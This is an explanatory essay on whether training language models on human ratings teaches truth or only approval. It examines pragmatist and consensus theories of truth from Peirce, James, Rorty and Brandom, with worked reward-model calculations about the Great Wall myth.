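# Pragmatist and consensus theories of truth, and whether training on human approval teaches language models truth

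## The objection that preference training teaches only approval, and the reply to it

On the familiar theory of truth, a claim is true if it fits the facts. Pragmatist and consensus theories instead make truth a matter of endorsement. They hold that a claim is true if investigation would in the end settle on it, or if people would agree to it after discussing it freely with the evidence before them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Pragmatic Theory of Truth* (2019) credits the American logician Charles Sanders Peirce with the earliest pragmatic theory of truth. He published it in 1878, and philosophers have been amending it ever since.

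Companies train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, partly on people's ratings of their answers. Critics object that this teaches a model what people approve of, and people approve of many false claims. One reply draws on pragmatist and consensus theories to argue that if truth is itself a kind of endorsement, then training on endorsement is training on truth, or close to it. The strength of this reply depends on how closely the raters' endorsement matches the kind that counts as truth under these theories.

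### From ratings to rewards

A language model is first trained to predict text. Its developers run a huge amount of writing through it and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it gives a higher probability to whatever word comes next. The resulting model can continue a passage but does not reliably answer questions. In an example from Lambert (2025), *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a model at this stage was given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It produced the name George W. Bush and then rambled on about executive orders and plant breeders' rights. A model with further training named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped. Both models got the name right, and the visible difference was in how they answered. Lambert describes preference training, one of the later stages, as largely about style and about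 preferences that are hard to quantify.

Developers turned to human ratings because they could not write down what they wanted. In reinforcement learning, a system tries things and receives a numerical reward for doing well. This suits games, which have their own scores, but a good answer to a question has no such score. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists what a score would have to measure, including accuracy, relevance, politeness and honesty about uncertainty, and no simple rule captures all of that. People can still compare two answers and say which is better. Researchers showed in 2017 that a system could learn a reward from such comparisons, and by 2022 they were using the method to make language models follow instructions.

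It works like this. A rater reads a question and two answers, A and B, and picks one. Developers collect many such picks and fit a reward model to them, which is a second network that takes a question and an answer and returns a number, r. They adjust it until its numbers predict the picks as well as possible under the rule

P(a rater picks A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

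The function σ turns a difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability approaches 1 as A's lead grows. The difference r(A) − r(B) equals the natural logarithm of the odds that a rater picks A. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published this model of paired comparisons in *Biometrika* in 1952, and recent work on reward learning, such as *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026), still cites them.

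Suppose someone asks whether an astronaut on the Moon could see the Great Wall of China with the naked eye. Answer A says yes, confidently and with some colourful detail, and answer B correctly says no. Of 100 raters, 70 pick A. The fit chooses the value of d = r(A) − r(B) that makes this result most probable, which is the value that maximises σ(d)⁷⁰(1 − σ(d))³⁰. The maximum is at σ(d) = 0.7, so d = ln(7/3), or about 0.85, and the false answer scores 0.85 higher than the true one. The calculation uses only the raters' choices, so a true answer that 70 of 100 raters preferred to a false one would also score 0.85 higher.

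The developers then train the language model to produce answers that score high. In the standard formulation, which *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) sets out, training maximises the model's reward, with a penalty that keeps it close to the starting model. If the penalty has strength β, the optimal model multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward, and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the starting model gave the true answer about the Wall four times in five and the false one otherwise, and β = 1. Training multiplies the odds on the false answer by 7/3, from 1:4 to 7:12, so its share rises from 20% to about 37%. With a weaker penalty, it would rise further.

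A reward model scores answers that no rater has seen, so what it learns from one set of questions affects its scores on others. If confidence won over the 70, confident answers on unrelated subjects will probably score higher too. Some developers skip the reward model and use direct preference optimisation, a popular alternative that raises the probability of the answers raters picked and lowers that of the answers they rejected. Both methods use the same picks, so any problem with learning truth from picks applies to both.

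The objection applies only to preference training, which is one part of how current models are trained. Lambert also describes a newer stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which works in domains where a program can check the result. Whether a proof checks or code runs does not depend on a rater's opinion. The objection still applies where no such check exists, as with advice, summaries, explanations and many ordinary questions of fact.

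### What a model's states track

Whether preference training teaches truth depends on what the model's internal states come to track. A state is any condition of a system that can differ from one occasion to the next, such as the firing of a neuron or a pattern of activity in a network. A state tracks something if it varies with that thing and selection kept the state because it does. Smoke varies with fire, but it tracks nothing because it was never selected for doing so. Certain neurons in the visual cortex track edges because they fire when an edge is in view and evolution preserved them for that reason. They still track edges when an optical illusion makes them fire where there is no edge, which is why we call that firing a mistake.

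A state can therefore track a thing and often get it wrong, so a chatbot whose states tracked truth might still make many errors. A chatbot whose states tracked approval might be right nearly all the time, so the endorsement objection is different from the common complaint that chatbots make errors.

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) apply this way of thinking to whether a language model's states can be about things outside language, or whether human readers supply all the meaning. On their account, a state is about something in the world under two conditions. It must carry information about that thing, and it must have a history of selection that gives it the function of carrying that information. The journal version (2026) keeps both conditions.

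The information condition is the easier one to meet. Developers train models on text written by people who live in the world, so the text carries information about the world. The link is indirect, but so are many of ours. Most people have never been near enriched uranium and can still think about it, because they learned about it from others who have dealt with it.

Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on preference training to meet the selection condition. They imagine judges who rank answers solely by which contains more truth and fewer falsehoods. Training on those rankings strengthens the internal states that help the model answer accurately, because those states carry information about how things are. The states thereby acquire the function of tracking the facts. The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objected that such a marginal procedure could hardly make the difference between meaning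 and its absence. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that preference training can explain how models' states get a standard of correctness without explaining why models are impressive.

They also argue, more tentatively, that predicting text can be enough in narrow domains. Researchers trained a small network, Othello-GPT, only to predict moves in transcripts of Othello games, and found that it had developed internal states that encode the board position. When they altered those states, the predicted moves changed to match. If the argument holds, a model may track some facts before any rater has seen its answers, and preference training then acts on states that already have a function.

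In this account, what a model's states are about depends heavily on its training history. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an untrained network that happens to have exactly the parameters of a trained model, and conclude that its states would be about nothing. So the answers alone cannot show what a model tracks, and one has to know why training kept the states that produce them.

The objector replies that the imagined judges make things too easy. A judge instructed by a company to pick the truer answer can only pick the one she believes to be truer. The model's reward depends on her ranking, which reflects the facts only through her beliefs. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) starts from a closely related worry, that feedback grows less reliable as systems grow more capable. It proposes modelling what the evaluator believes about a system's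 behaviour in order to interpret her feedback properly.

Suppose that raters prefer the true answer on 90 of 100 questions and a popular mistake on the other ten. A state that marks the true answer picks the preferred answer 90 times, while a state that marks the answer raters will prefer picks it all 100 times. If both states are available, training favours the second because of the ten questions on which raters prefer the mistake.

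This argument proves a little less than it seems to, and the objection is strongest as a claim about the states that determine which answer the model gives. Since raters usually prefer the true answer, a state that marks the true answer is very useful for predicting what raters will like, and training may well preserve it for that use. A model might then carry accurate information about the Great Wall and still give the popular answer.

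A defender can give a better reply by appealing to the edge-detecting neurons. Those neurons respond to patterns of light, and evolution rewarded survival, yet we say they track edges because the presence of real edges explains why their firing helped. In the same way, truth might explain why approved answers won approval. That explanation is good where raters looked the matter up and picked the answer that checked out, but it fails where they picked the answer that sounded surer. The dispute therefore depends on why raters approve the answers they do, which is a question about raters and their working conditions at least as much as about networks.

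Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge the difficulty and limit their claim to domains in which the people running the training emphasised factual accuracy. In a later post on their paper, they also allow that a model may track whatever features of the world matter for prediction or reward, and that the contents of its states could be partly "alien" to us. Cojocariu rejects their account more thoroughly, holding in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* that the problem remains unsolved. The endorsement objection is narrower, since someone making it can grant that a model's states are about something and still ask whether that something is truth.

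### The objection and the reply in premises

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, put the complaint bluntly in a remark that Willison (2024) reposted. A reward model, he wrote, is "just a vibe check", a stand-in for what looks good to people and no measure of whether a problem has been solved. Set out in steps, the objection runs:

1. Preference training strengthens a model's internal states because, and so far as, they help to produce answers that raters approve.
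2. A state tracks the property on account of which selection kept it.
3. Winning the approval of raters is one property, and being true is another.
4. So the states that preference training shapes track approval and not truth.

Someone could dispute the account of tracking in step 2, or say about step 1 that truth often lies behind the approval. The reply that draws on theories of truth goes after step 3. It has two premises of its own:

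- **R1.** Truth is ideal endorsement. A claim is true exactly if inquirers with enough evidence, enough time and freedom to criticise would endorse it.
- **R2.** Rater approval approximates ideal endorsement.

If both hold, approval and truth are the same sort of thing under worse and better conditions respectively. The 70 raters who picked the wrong answer about the Wall were in a hurry, or had heard the story at school and had no reason to doubt it. If they had an hour and a book on optics, they would change their minds, and according to R1 the truth is the view they would then hold.

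Someone who thinks that truth is fit with the facts can also accept R2, since the claim that raters are mostly right needs no theory of endorsement. On that view, though, it is always a further question whether better conditions for raters would bring their approval closer to the truth. R1 guarantees that they would, at least in the limit, because under R1 truth is what approval becomes when conditions are good enough.

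R1 does not make step 3 false, though. What people now endorse and what they would endorse under ideal conditions are still different properties. R2 has to keep the gap between them small, and it is not clear that a small gap is enough. A heart makes a sound nearly every time it pumps, but hearts exist because they pump, and the sound is a by-product. By the same standard, a state that training kept because it won approval tracks approval, even if truth accompanies approval 99 times in 100. The defender can say that tracking something close to truth is good enough for practical purposes, or argue, as with the edge detectors, that good approval wins out because it responds to what ideal inquirers would respond to. Either way, she needs to know a good deal about how raters actually judge.

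A stronger version of the reply avoids all this by dropping the word "ideal". If truth is actual endorsement, then what the raters approve is true because they approve it, so step 3 is false and R2 is no longer needed. William James, Peirce's contemporary, wrote in 1907 that truth "is only the expedient in the way of our thinking", and people have often read him as holding a similar view, although he added that he meant expedient in the long run and on the whole. In the worked case, 70 of 100 raters preferred a false answer about the Great Wall. If the standard of truth is what most of those raters prefer, the answer is true, and nobody can describe the case as one in which they preferred a false answer. Peirce rejected this version, writing in 1908 that if truth consists in satisfaction, it cannot be "any actual satisfaction", only the satisfaction that inquiry would reach if people pursued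 it all the way.

R1 has two main rivals. On a correspondence theory, a claim is true if it corresponds to reality. Endorsement of any grade is then at best evidence of truth, and even perfect inquirers might in principle agree on something false or never find out something true. R1 conflicts with this because it implies that a claim can't be true unless inquirers would at some point endorse it. On a deflationary theory, truth is not a substantial property. To call "snow is white" true is to say that snow is white, and the word "true" is useful mainly in generalisations such as "everything she told the court was true". R1 conflicts with this too, because it implies that there is something informative to say about what all true claims have in common. Both rivals are compatible with raters often being right. On a deflationary view, the question whether training teaches truth becomes a great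 many smaller questions, such as whether training leads a model to say that the Wall is visible from the Moon only if the Wall is visible from there.

### Three claims that separate the positions

The first claim, that the Great Wall of China is visible to the naked eye from the Moon, is false. The Wall is long but at most around ten metres wide, and the Moon is some 384,000 kilometres away, so seeing the Wall from there would be like seeing a human hair from more than two and a half kilometres away. Many people believe the claim anyway. Actual endorsement can favour it, as it did with the 70 raters, but ideal endorsement goes against it once someone does the arithmetic. R1 therefore gives the right verdict here. The example is a problem for R2 and for the stronger version that makes truth depend on actual endorsement.

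Some claims leave inquirers no evidence to work with. Consider the claim that an odd number of pigeons stood in St Mark's Square in Venice at noon on 1 March 1850, and suppose that nobody counted them and no trace survives from which anyone could work out the number. The number was still odd or even. Raters who had to choose between "odd" and "even" would presumably split evenly, which gives a fitted difference of ln(1) = 0, so preference training would push a model toward neither answer. That seems right for the ratings, but the case is a problem for R1. It is hard to see how more time and criticism would lead inquirers to endorse either answer, yet one of the two seems to be true. A correspondence theorist can accept this, because on her view the actual number of pigeons makes one answer true whether or not anyone counted.

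The remaining example is a social judgment: *this apology is polite*, said of a note that a neighbour left after a noisy party. If 90 of 100 raters call it polite, the fitted difference between "polite" and "not polite" is ln(9), about 2.2, and it is much less obvious here that this number leaves something out. What counts as polite depends on how people in a community take such notes, so the verdict of its members may be part of what makes the claim true. Raters can still be wrong. Someone from elsewhere may not notice that the note is sarcastic, and most raters may not know, as a rater from next door might, that it is the fourth this month.

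## Truth as what satisfies us or what our peers accept

If truth were actual endorsement, the reply would succeed at once. Readers most often attribute this view to James and to the American philosopher Richard Rorty (1931–2007). James tied truth to what is satisfying to believe, and Rorty connected it to what our peers accept. But both said more than their best-known sentences suggest, and the rest separates truth from approval.

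### James on the expedient

James set out his account in a public lecture, *Pragmatism's Conception of Truth* (1907). He accepts the dictionary definition, that a true idea agrees with reality, and asks what this agreement consists in. An idea can agree with a thing by copying it. Someone who shuts her eyes and pictures the clock on the wall has a fair copy of its dial. But unless she is a clockmaker, her idea of its mechanism is hardly a copy, and it is difficult to say what a copy of a spring's elasticity would be.

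James concludes that an idea agrees with reality mostly by guiding us. A man lost and starving in the woods finds what looks like a cow-path. If he thinks there is a house at the end and follows the path, he saves himself. His idea agrees with reality because it leads him to the house, and it is useful to him for the same reason. James therefore thinks it makes no difference whether we say the idea is useful because it is true or true because it is useful.

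We never check most of our beliefs directly. James compares them to banknotes, which pass as long as nobody refuses them. The notes keep their value only if there is cash behind them somewhere, and our unchecked beliefs likewise depend on somebody having checked some beliefs directly.

James says truth is the expedient "in the long run" because a belief that fits all our experience so far may not fit what comes next. Ptolemaic astronomy, which put the Earth at the centre of the universe, was expedient for centuries. James calls it true within the limits of its users' experience, but "absolutely" false. He adds that when later evidence shows how things were in the past, they were that way even if nobody at the time suspected it. For James, the absolutely true is whatever no further experience will ever alter. That is close to ideal endorsement, although Peirce thought James had made truth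 too much a matter of present satisfaction.

On this fuller account, the claim that an astronaut on the Moon could see the Great Wall is like a bad banknote that few people have refused. Someone who repeats it at dinner gets an interested response and suffers no harm, and the 70 raters who picked it were doing much the same. Nobody ever checked it directly, but James also accepts indirect checks, and arithmetic using the Wall's width and the Moon's distance counts against the claim. He would therefore have to call the belief false. It counts as true only if his formula is shortened to leave out the long run.

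Ratings also lack the test by action that made satisfaction relevant to truth. The man in the woods is satisfied because he acted on his idea and found the house. A rater is more like someone who reads two descriptions of where the path goes and picks the one she prefers, without walking it. A user who rates a chatbot's directions after following them comes closer to what James had in mind, although users' satisfaction has its own drawbacks as a training signal. James says that truth in science gives us the largest possible sum of satisfactions, including those of taste, but that consistency with earlier truths and new facts always comes first. The rule for fitting a reward model does not give consistency priority over charm.

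### Russell's objections

Bertrand Russell (1872–1970) was a persistent early critic of James, and his *Philosophical Essays* (1910) includes one essay on pragmatism and another on James's conception of truth. The two simplest objections to equating truth with usefulness are that some truths are useless and some falsehoods are useful. Knowing whether the number of pigeons in St Mark's Square is odd or even, for example, is of no use to anyone. A navigator who steers by the stars can treat them as points on a sphere that turns around the Earth, and the method works even though no such sphere exists.

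James had an answer to each. He said we store up truths we have no use for because almost any object may become important some day. This works for the dates and distances in reference books, but it is hard to imagine when the pigeons would matter. He expected useful falsehoods to be exposed in the long run, and often they are. But a false belief about something remote may never cause anyone trouble, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that James never says how long the long run should be. One person's lifetime is probably too short to expose the belief about the Great Wall, since most believers could hold it all their lives without inconvenience. The long run therefore has to include the experience of everyone, or of everyone who looks into the matter.

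Russell's other objection is that usefulness is often harder to establish than truth. bethinking's *Some Problems with Pragmatism* quotes him as saying that it is far easier to settle whether Popes have always been infallible than whether the effects of thinking them infallible are on the whole good. This is a serious objection because usefulness was supposed to be easier to grasp than the obscure relation of correspondence. A rough calculation settles whether the belief about the Wall is true. To settle whether it does good on the whole, someone would have to weigh the pleasure it gives and the visitors it attracts against the number of schoolchildren it misleads, and it is unclear how to begin. The difficulty also repeats, because "believing this is useful" is itself a claim, and if truth is usefulness, that claim is true only if believing *it* is useful, and so on.

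Preference training avoids the difficulty by measuring something simpler than usefulness. Developers can easily count which responses people pick, but a pick records what appealed to one person at one moment. It doesn't directly measure what will serve people in the long run and on the whole, which is the kind of satisfaction that James identified with truth. Because that kind is at least as hard to measure as truth itself, it is difficult to use James to defend training on approval.

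Russell and the American philosopher Arthur Lovejoy also accused James of confusing two senses in which an idea can "work". A prediction works in the first sense if it comes true. A belief works in the second sense if holding it does the believer good. *Some Problems with Pragmatism* illustrates the first sense with the prediction that the 1994 baseball strike would be over by the end of that year, which would have worked only if the strike had ended in time (it didn't). Working in this sense seems to be the same as fitting the facts. The second sense is different, but under it, false beliefs that make people happy would be true.

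James thought his critics were reading him uncharitably. In the 1907 lecture he had already called it an "impudent slander" to say that pragmatists call true whatever they find it pleasant to say, since a pragmatist feels constrained by both everything already established and the evidence of the senses. Two years later, in *The Meaning of Truth*, he restated his formula word for word and noted that few critics had defended it. He also granted Russell's point about the Popes and denied ever having held anything so silly.

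Half a century later, Russell wrote in *My Philosophical Development* that James's explanation seemed to him even sillier than the view he had first attributed to James. As Russell understood it, what counts for James is whether the believer thinks the consequences of a belief are good, so people with opposite beliefs can each be believing truly. Russell's example was the authorship of *Hamlet*. Who wrote the play depends on what happened when it was written, but on James's account, he complained, only the feelings of present-day critics would matter.

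Russell's reading is hard to reconcile with what James says about Ptolemy, but it would help defenders of preference training most. If a belief can be true for the people who find it satisfying, then "the Wall is visible from the Moon" is true for the 70 raters who picked that answer and false for the other 30. Training that favours the first answer would then promote one group's truths at the expense of another's, and calling that answer "true for most raters" would mean only that it was popular.

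Some defenders of pragmatism reject this reading. In *Pragmatist Truth in the Post-Truth Age*, Pihlström argues that a pragmatist conception can protect the fundamental role of truth, and he tries to include in it an ethical norm of sincerity in seeking the truth. A rater who picks an answer mainly to finish a batch does not meet that norm, even if the answer is true.

### Rorty and the cautionary use of "true"

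Rorty came to the subject through John Dewey, the third of the classical American pragmatists. Dewey thought philosophers had attached too many assumptions to the word "truth". By 1938 he was describing the goal of inquiry as "warranted assertibility", the status a claim earns through controlled testing. The logician W. V. Quine complained that this was a way "to avoid the truth predicate and limp along with warranted belief".

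In *Philosophy and the Mirror of Nature* (1979), Rorty glossed Dewey's notion of warranted assertibility as "what our peers will, *ceteris paribus*, let us get away with saying". He thought philosophers who want truth to be more than that are trying to explain something that needs no explaining. His gloss leaves out Dewey's controlled testing and keeps only an audience willing to let a remark pass. Raters are an audience too, so the phrase is attractive to anyone who wants to defend training on ratings.

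Whether the claim about the Great Wall is accepted then depends on who one's peers are. Guests at a dinner party will probably let it pass, and astronomers will not. Rorty would have accepted that the claim is justified to the guests and unjustified to the astronomers. But reading his phrase as a definition of truth creates a problem, because the same claim would be true among the guests and false among the astronomers.

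In a 1986 essay on the philosopher Donald Davidson, Rorty distinguished several uses of the word "true". We use it to endorse what someone has said, and to talk about sentences, as when we say that "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. We also use it to warn, which Rorty called the cautionary use. For example, a doctor may tell a colleague that his diagnosis is fully justified by the tests but perhaps not true.

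The warning makes sense only if being true differs from being accepted. If "true" meant "accepted by our peers", then "our peers accept this claim, but perhaps it is not true" would mean "our peers accept this claim, but perhaps our peers do not accept it". The first sentence is a sensible thing to say about the Great Wall, but the second is a contradiction. So "true" does not mean "actually accepted", and Rorty's own account of how we use the word allows a claim to be false even though all our peers accept it. By the same reasoning, a claim that raters accept can be false.

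Rorty took the warning that a justified belief may not be true to mean that a better audience, perhaps a future one, might have grounds for rejecting the belief. The raters who favoured the Wall would fail to justify their choice to people who had done the arithmetic. This resembles ideal endorsement, but Rorty did not equate truth with the verdict of an ideal audience, because he thought that we could always imagine a better audience and so none could be final. He therefore supports neither R1 nor the stronger version of the reply that relies on actual endorsement.

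He did think that the difference between truth and justification makes no difference to what anyone should do. To decide whether to believe something now, I can only look at the reasons for and against it, so checking whether it is true is the same activity as checking whether it is justified. This is persuasive for a single person making up her mind, but less so for a company deciding whose approval to train on. If the company can choose between hurried raters and lecturers in optics, the difference between "these people accept it" and "it would hold up before better judges" has a practical effect on whom it hires and how much it pays them.

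Rorty conceded more in 2000, when he replied to the philosopher Bjørn Ramberg by acknowledging "the inescapability of the normative" and revising his long-held views on realism. According to Voparil (2026), the account Rorty came to endorse, which he took from Davidson, includes a commitment to truth in the semantic sense. A defender of training on approval would therefore want to quote mainly one phrase of Rorty's, from 1979.

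### Human feedback as the standard of correctness

Arai and Tsugawa (2024) make the case for chatbots in particular in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, drawing on Robert Brandom, a student of Rorty's, whose *Making It Explicit* (1994) is the main statement of inferentialism. On this view, a sentence gets its meaning from what follows from it and what it rules out. Someone who says that an apple is red all over is committed to its being coloured and loses the right to say that it is green. In what Brandom calls scorekeeping, the people she talks to keep track of what she is committed to and what she is entitled to say, and they hold her to it.

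Arai and Tsugawa's argument runs roughly as follows.

1. A text-only language model is connected to the world only through its training text, people's ratings of its answers and its conversations with users.
2. People can alter all three as they like, so nothing guarantees that the model represents the world.
3. A correspondence theory of truth is therefore unsuitable for such a model.
4. A theory that places truth inside the model alone is unsuitable too, because a chatbot takes part in public exchanges with people.
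5. In public exchanges, the norms that participants enforce on one another, partly through sanctions, determine what is correct.
6. Preference training is such a practice, with low ratings as the sanctions.
7. So human feedback, and the reward model fitted to it, determine what is correct for a chatbot to say, and a consensus theory of truth suits it best.

The conclusion is almost exactly what defenders of preference training need, but several steps can be challenged. Premise 2 shows only that someone could break the link between a model and the world, not that there is no link. Parents could also raise a child to believe nonsense about apples, and a thermometer gives the wrong reading if someone holds a match under it. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that this same indirect link is enough to carry information about the world.

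Arai and Tsugawa restrict Premise 1 to models that take in only language, so it does not cover the many current chatbots that also accept images. Even for text, training with verifiable rewards corrects a model using something other than people's opinions.

Premise 6 depends on a loose sense of "sanction". For Brandom, participants challenge one another's claims and ask for reasons, and an objection can itself be challenged. A rater picks an answer without any such exchange. The pick is also a preference between two answers, and it may reflect their length or tone rather than an error in the rejected one. If a rater prefers the shorter of two accurate answers, the longer one has not broken a rule against saying false things.

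### The rainbow-coloured apples

Arai and Tsugawa support premise 2 with a thought experiment in which someone replaces every occurrence of "Apples are red" in the training data with "Apples are rainbow-colored". The model would probably then say that apples are rainbow-colored. They conclude that truths about the world reach a model only through people, who can easily distort them.

The example supports the endorsement objection better than it supports a consensus theory. If people have *distorted* a truth, then the truth was one thing and they made the model say another. Suppose raters then reward the model for repeating the new sentence. According to step 7, their feedback determines what is correct for the model to say, so the new sentence is correct and nothing has been distorted. If people did distort the truth, feedback cannot be the whole standard of correctness.

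An inferentialist could reply that a single altered sentence would conflict with the rest of the training text, which also says that apples ripen from green to red, that painters use red for them and that Snow White's was as red as blood. A good scorekeeper would notice the conflict. This reply has some force, and it explains why crude tampering often fails. But someone patient enough could alter the other sentences too. The text would then be consistent and the raters could all approve it, even though real apples would still be red.

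The problem is worse because Arai and Tsugawa extend the account to training in which one language model rates another. They still count this as a system of norms, even though no people take part. If feedback determines truth there too, two models that rewarded each other for saying that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon would make that claim true between them. A defender could accept this and say that "true" here means only "correct in that exchange", but then nobody outside the exchange has a reason to care whether the models' answers are true.

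Arai and Tsugawa also combine two different views of truth that are in tension. They say that when a chatbot calls a claim true, it is only expressing its commitment to the claim, which is Brandom's own view of what the word does. They also say that interaction with human raters establishes truth. But on the expressive view, someone can commit herself to a claim that everyone else rejects and call it true without contradicting herself.

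### What is done and what is correct

Brandom provides the strongest reason to resist step 7. Some philosophers have tried to explain norms as regularities in behaviour, so that the correct thing to do is whatever people in a community are disposed to do. Brandom objects, in a passage that Arai and Tsugawa quote, that such accounts may lose the distinction between "what is done and what is correct or ought to be done". If correctness is only what people regularly do, nothing a community regularly does can be a mistake.

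Ratings record only what raters did, so if the standard of correctness comes from the ratings, the raters who favoured the answer that the Wall is visible made no mistake. Late in his book, Brandom argues more generally that everyone in a community can be wrong about how its own concepts apply. His view is therefore hard to use in support of a theory on which the community's verdict settles what is true.

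Arai and Tsugawa answer this difficulty by distinguishing internal and external views of a norm. They take the distinction from Sapalski (2025), who draws on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Hart's example was a traffic light. An observer who doesn't know the rules can learn that cars usually stop when the light turns red, and can predict this as he predicts rain from clouds. Drivers, describing the same behaviour, treat the red light as a reason to stop and criticise people who drive through it. Arai and Tsugawa suggest that feedback can likewise be a causal process when viewed from outside and a practice with real standards when viewed from within.

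This does show that a norm can exist in a world made of physical processes, which was one of their aims. It does not show that the raters' verdicts determine what is true, because the internal view still includes the distinction between what raters accept and what is true. Suppose a rater follows an instruction to prefer accurate answers and picks the answer that the Wall is visible from the Moon. Later she works out how thin the Wall would look from there. She will say that she picked the wrong answer, not that her answer was accurate until she changed her mind. The norm she was trying to follow concerned the Wall, and her pick was an attempt to apply it.

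Perhaps the relevant internal view is the model's, and for the model a good answer is simply a rewarded one. But Arai and Tsugawa say it remains an open question whether language models are rational agents that use concepts at all. If they are not, they have no internal view of any norm, and only the external description applies to them. On that description, preference training disposes a model to say what raters like, as the endorsement objection claimed.

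### Giving up the aim of truth

One could also stop defending the link between approval and truth. The philosopher Shamik Dasgupta argued in 2025 that inquiry need not aim at truth. If he is right, one can accept the whole endorsement objection without being troubled by it, because finding that a model's states track something other than truth is not yet a criticism.

This removes one objection to preference training but is not an argument for it. Inquiry would still need some aim, and someone would have to show that pleasing raters serves it. The person who asked about the Great Wall presumably wanted to know whether an astronaut on the Moon could see it. She may have no interest in truth as such, and philosophers may be right that she needs none. But if the chatbot answers yes, she will still wrongly expect that an astronaut there could see the wall.

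## Truth as what inquiry would settle on: Peirce and Misak

Rorty would not equate truth with the verdict of an ideal audience, because he could always imagine a better one. Peirce built that endless improvement into his account by treating truth as the opinion investigation would settle on if it could continue as long as necessary. R1 is a simplified version of this view. Peirce took about thirty years to arrive at his view, and the changes he made along the way affect how much it helps someone defending training on approval.

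### From "fated" to "would"

Peirce came to truth through a rule for making ideas clear. In *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878), he argues that someone can use a word confidently, and even define it, without fully grasping the idea. To grasp it fully, she has to work out what practical effects she expects of the thing it describes. To call something hard, for example, is to expect that many other substances will not scratch it.

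Peirce then applied the rule to reality. He defined the real as whatever has characteristics that don't depend on what anybody thinks they are. To go beyond this definition, he asked what effect real things have on us, and answered that they cause beliefs. He then had to explain how true beliefs differ from false ones, and he found the difference in the way scientists come to agree. One physicist might measure the speed of light using the eclipses of Jupiter's moons, another using the apparent shift in the positions of the stars, and others using apparatus on the ground. Their results may differ at first, but they converge as each physicist improves his method. Peirce concluded that the truth is the opinion "fated to be ultimately agreed to by all who investigate", and that the real is what this opinion represents. By "fated" he meant only that the agreement is sure to happen.

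This seems to make reality depend on what people think, although Peirce had just defined it as what does not depend on that. He replied that reality is independent of what you or I or any finite number of people think, though not of thought in general. People could perversely accept an arbitrary claim, such as that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, for as long as the human race lasts. Peirce would still count it as false, because a later species able to investigate would come to a different opinion.

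Another passage in the same essay suggests the opposite. Peirce imagined a diamond that forms inside a cushion of soft cotton and stays there until it burns up, so its hardness is never tested. He said that calling this diamond soft would be awkward but not false, because what would have happened in circumstances that never arose is not a question of fact. By that reasoning, there is also no fact about what an investigation would have found if nobody ever carries it out, so truth extends only as far as the investigations that people will actually complete.

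Peirce later gave this up. In an online symposium on his book *Peirce on Realism and Idealism*, Robert Lane dates the change to the late 1890s at the latest. By then Peirce believed that there are facts about what would happen as well as about what does. On that view, the diamond was hard all along because it would have resisted a knife. Likewise, a claim can be true even if nobody looks into it, because investigators would have settled on it if they had looked. Andrew Howat, another contributor to the symposium, reports that most commentators think Peirce's account of truth probably fails without this move from "will" to "would".

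By 1901, Peirce's definition of truth included the conditional "would". He defined truth as a statement's agreement with "the ideal limit towards which endless investigation would tend to bring scientific belief". The sequence 1/2, 3/4, 7/8, 15/16 and so on has the limit 1 because its terms come as close to 1 as anyone could ask and stay that close, although none of them equals 1. Investigation might approach the truth in the same way without ever finishing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pragmatism* (2008) therefore takes "end" to mean a goal in the slogan that truth is the end of inquiry.

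No finite part of a sequence determines its limit, since the terms after the first million can take any values. A sequence can also move away from its limit for a while before approaching it. So even if truth is the limit of investigation, slightly better-informed raters need not be closer to it. For example, more of them might pick the wrong answer after spending an hour reading travellers' tales about the Great Wall.

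Some sequences, such as 0, 1, 0, 1 repeated for ever, have no limit. Russell asked in 1939 whether Peirce expected agreement because he was generalising from the history of research or because he optimistically believed that humanity can be perfected, and found the expectation rash either way. Quine objected in 1960 that we have no reason to suppose that all the evidence our senses could ever supply would favour one theory over every other.

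Peirce had already retreated from the claim they were attacking. In 1908 he told a friend that he did not hold it to be infallibly true that there is any belief a person would reach by inquiring far enough. "I only say that that alone is what I call Truth," he wrote. The 1878 essay exists in a bolder and a milder version. In the bolder one, scientists are "fully persuaded" that investigation will answer every question to which they can apply it, and in the milder one they have only a "cheerful hope" that it will. If agreement is only something to hope for, R1 does not imply that every question has a true answer, only that a claim on which investigation would never settle is not true.

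### Four ways to settle a belief

Agreement alone was never enough for Peirce, and he gave his reasons in *The Fixation of Belief* (1877), a year before the essay on clear ideas. *The Fixation of Belief* starts close to the view that truth is whatever satisfies us. Peirce describes doubt as an uneasy state that we struggle to escape, and belief as a calm one that gives us settled habits of action. He calls the struggle inquiry and says that its only object is to settle opinion. We may imagine that we want a *true* opinion, but a firm belief satisfies us completely whether it is true or false. If settling opinion were enough, a chatbot that ended its users' doubts would have done everything that inquiry can do. But Peirce goes on to ask which ways of settling a belief keep it settled.

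In what Peirce calls the method of tenacity, a person chooses an answer, keeps repeating it and avoids whatever might disturb it. A friend once begged Peirce not to read a certain newspaper in case it changed his mind about free trade. Peirce admits that tenacity can bring great peace of mind, and that it would be impertinent to call a man irrational when he has no wish to be rational. But the method fails for anyone who lives among other people, because sooner or later it occurs to him that their opinions are as good as his.

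In what Peirce calls the method of authority, an institution tries to settle beliefs for everyone by teaching approved doctrines to the young, keeping people ignorant of any reason to think otherwise and frightening dissenters into silence. Peirce notes that a general massacre has proved a very effective way to complete the process. He still ranks this method far above tenacity, both mentally and morally. Authority fails because no institution can regulate opinion on every subject. People form their own views on the subjects it neglects, and once they can connect one belief with another, these views start to unsettle the official ones.

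People can also adopt whatever seems "agreeable to reason" without much attention to observed facts, as Peirce thought many builders of philosophical systems had done. He called this the a priori method and considered it more respectable than tenacity or authority, but also the most obvious failure. It makes inquiry resemble the development of taste, and taste follows fashion. Raters who discussed which of two answers sounded more sensible would be using this method, however free and courteous their discussion.

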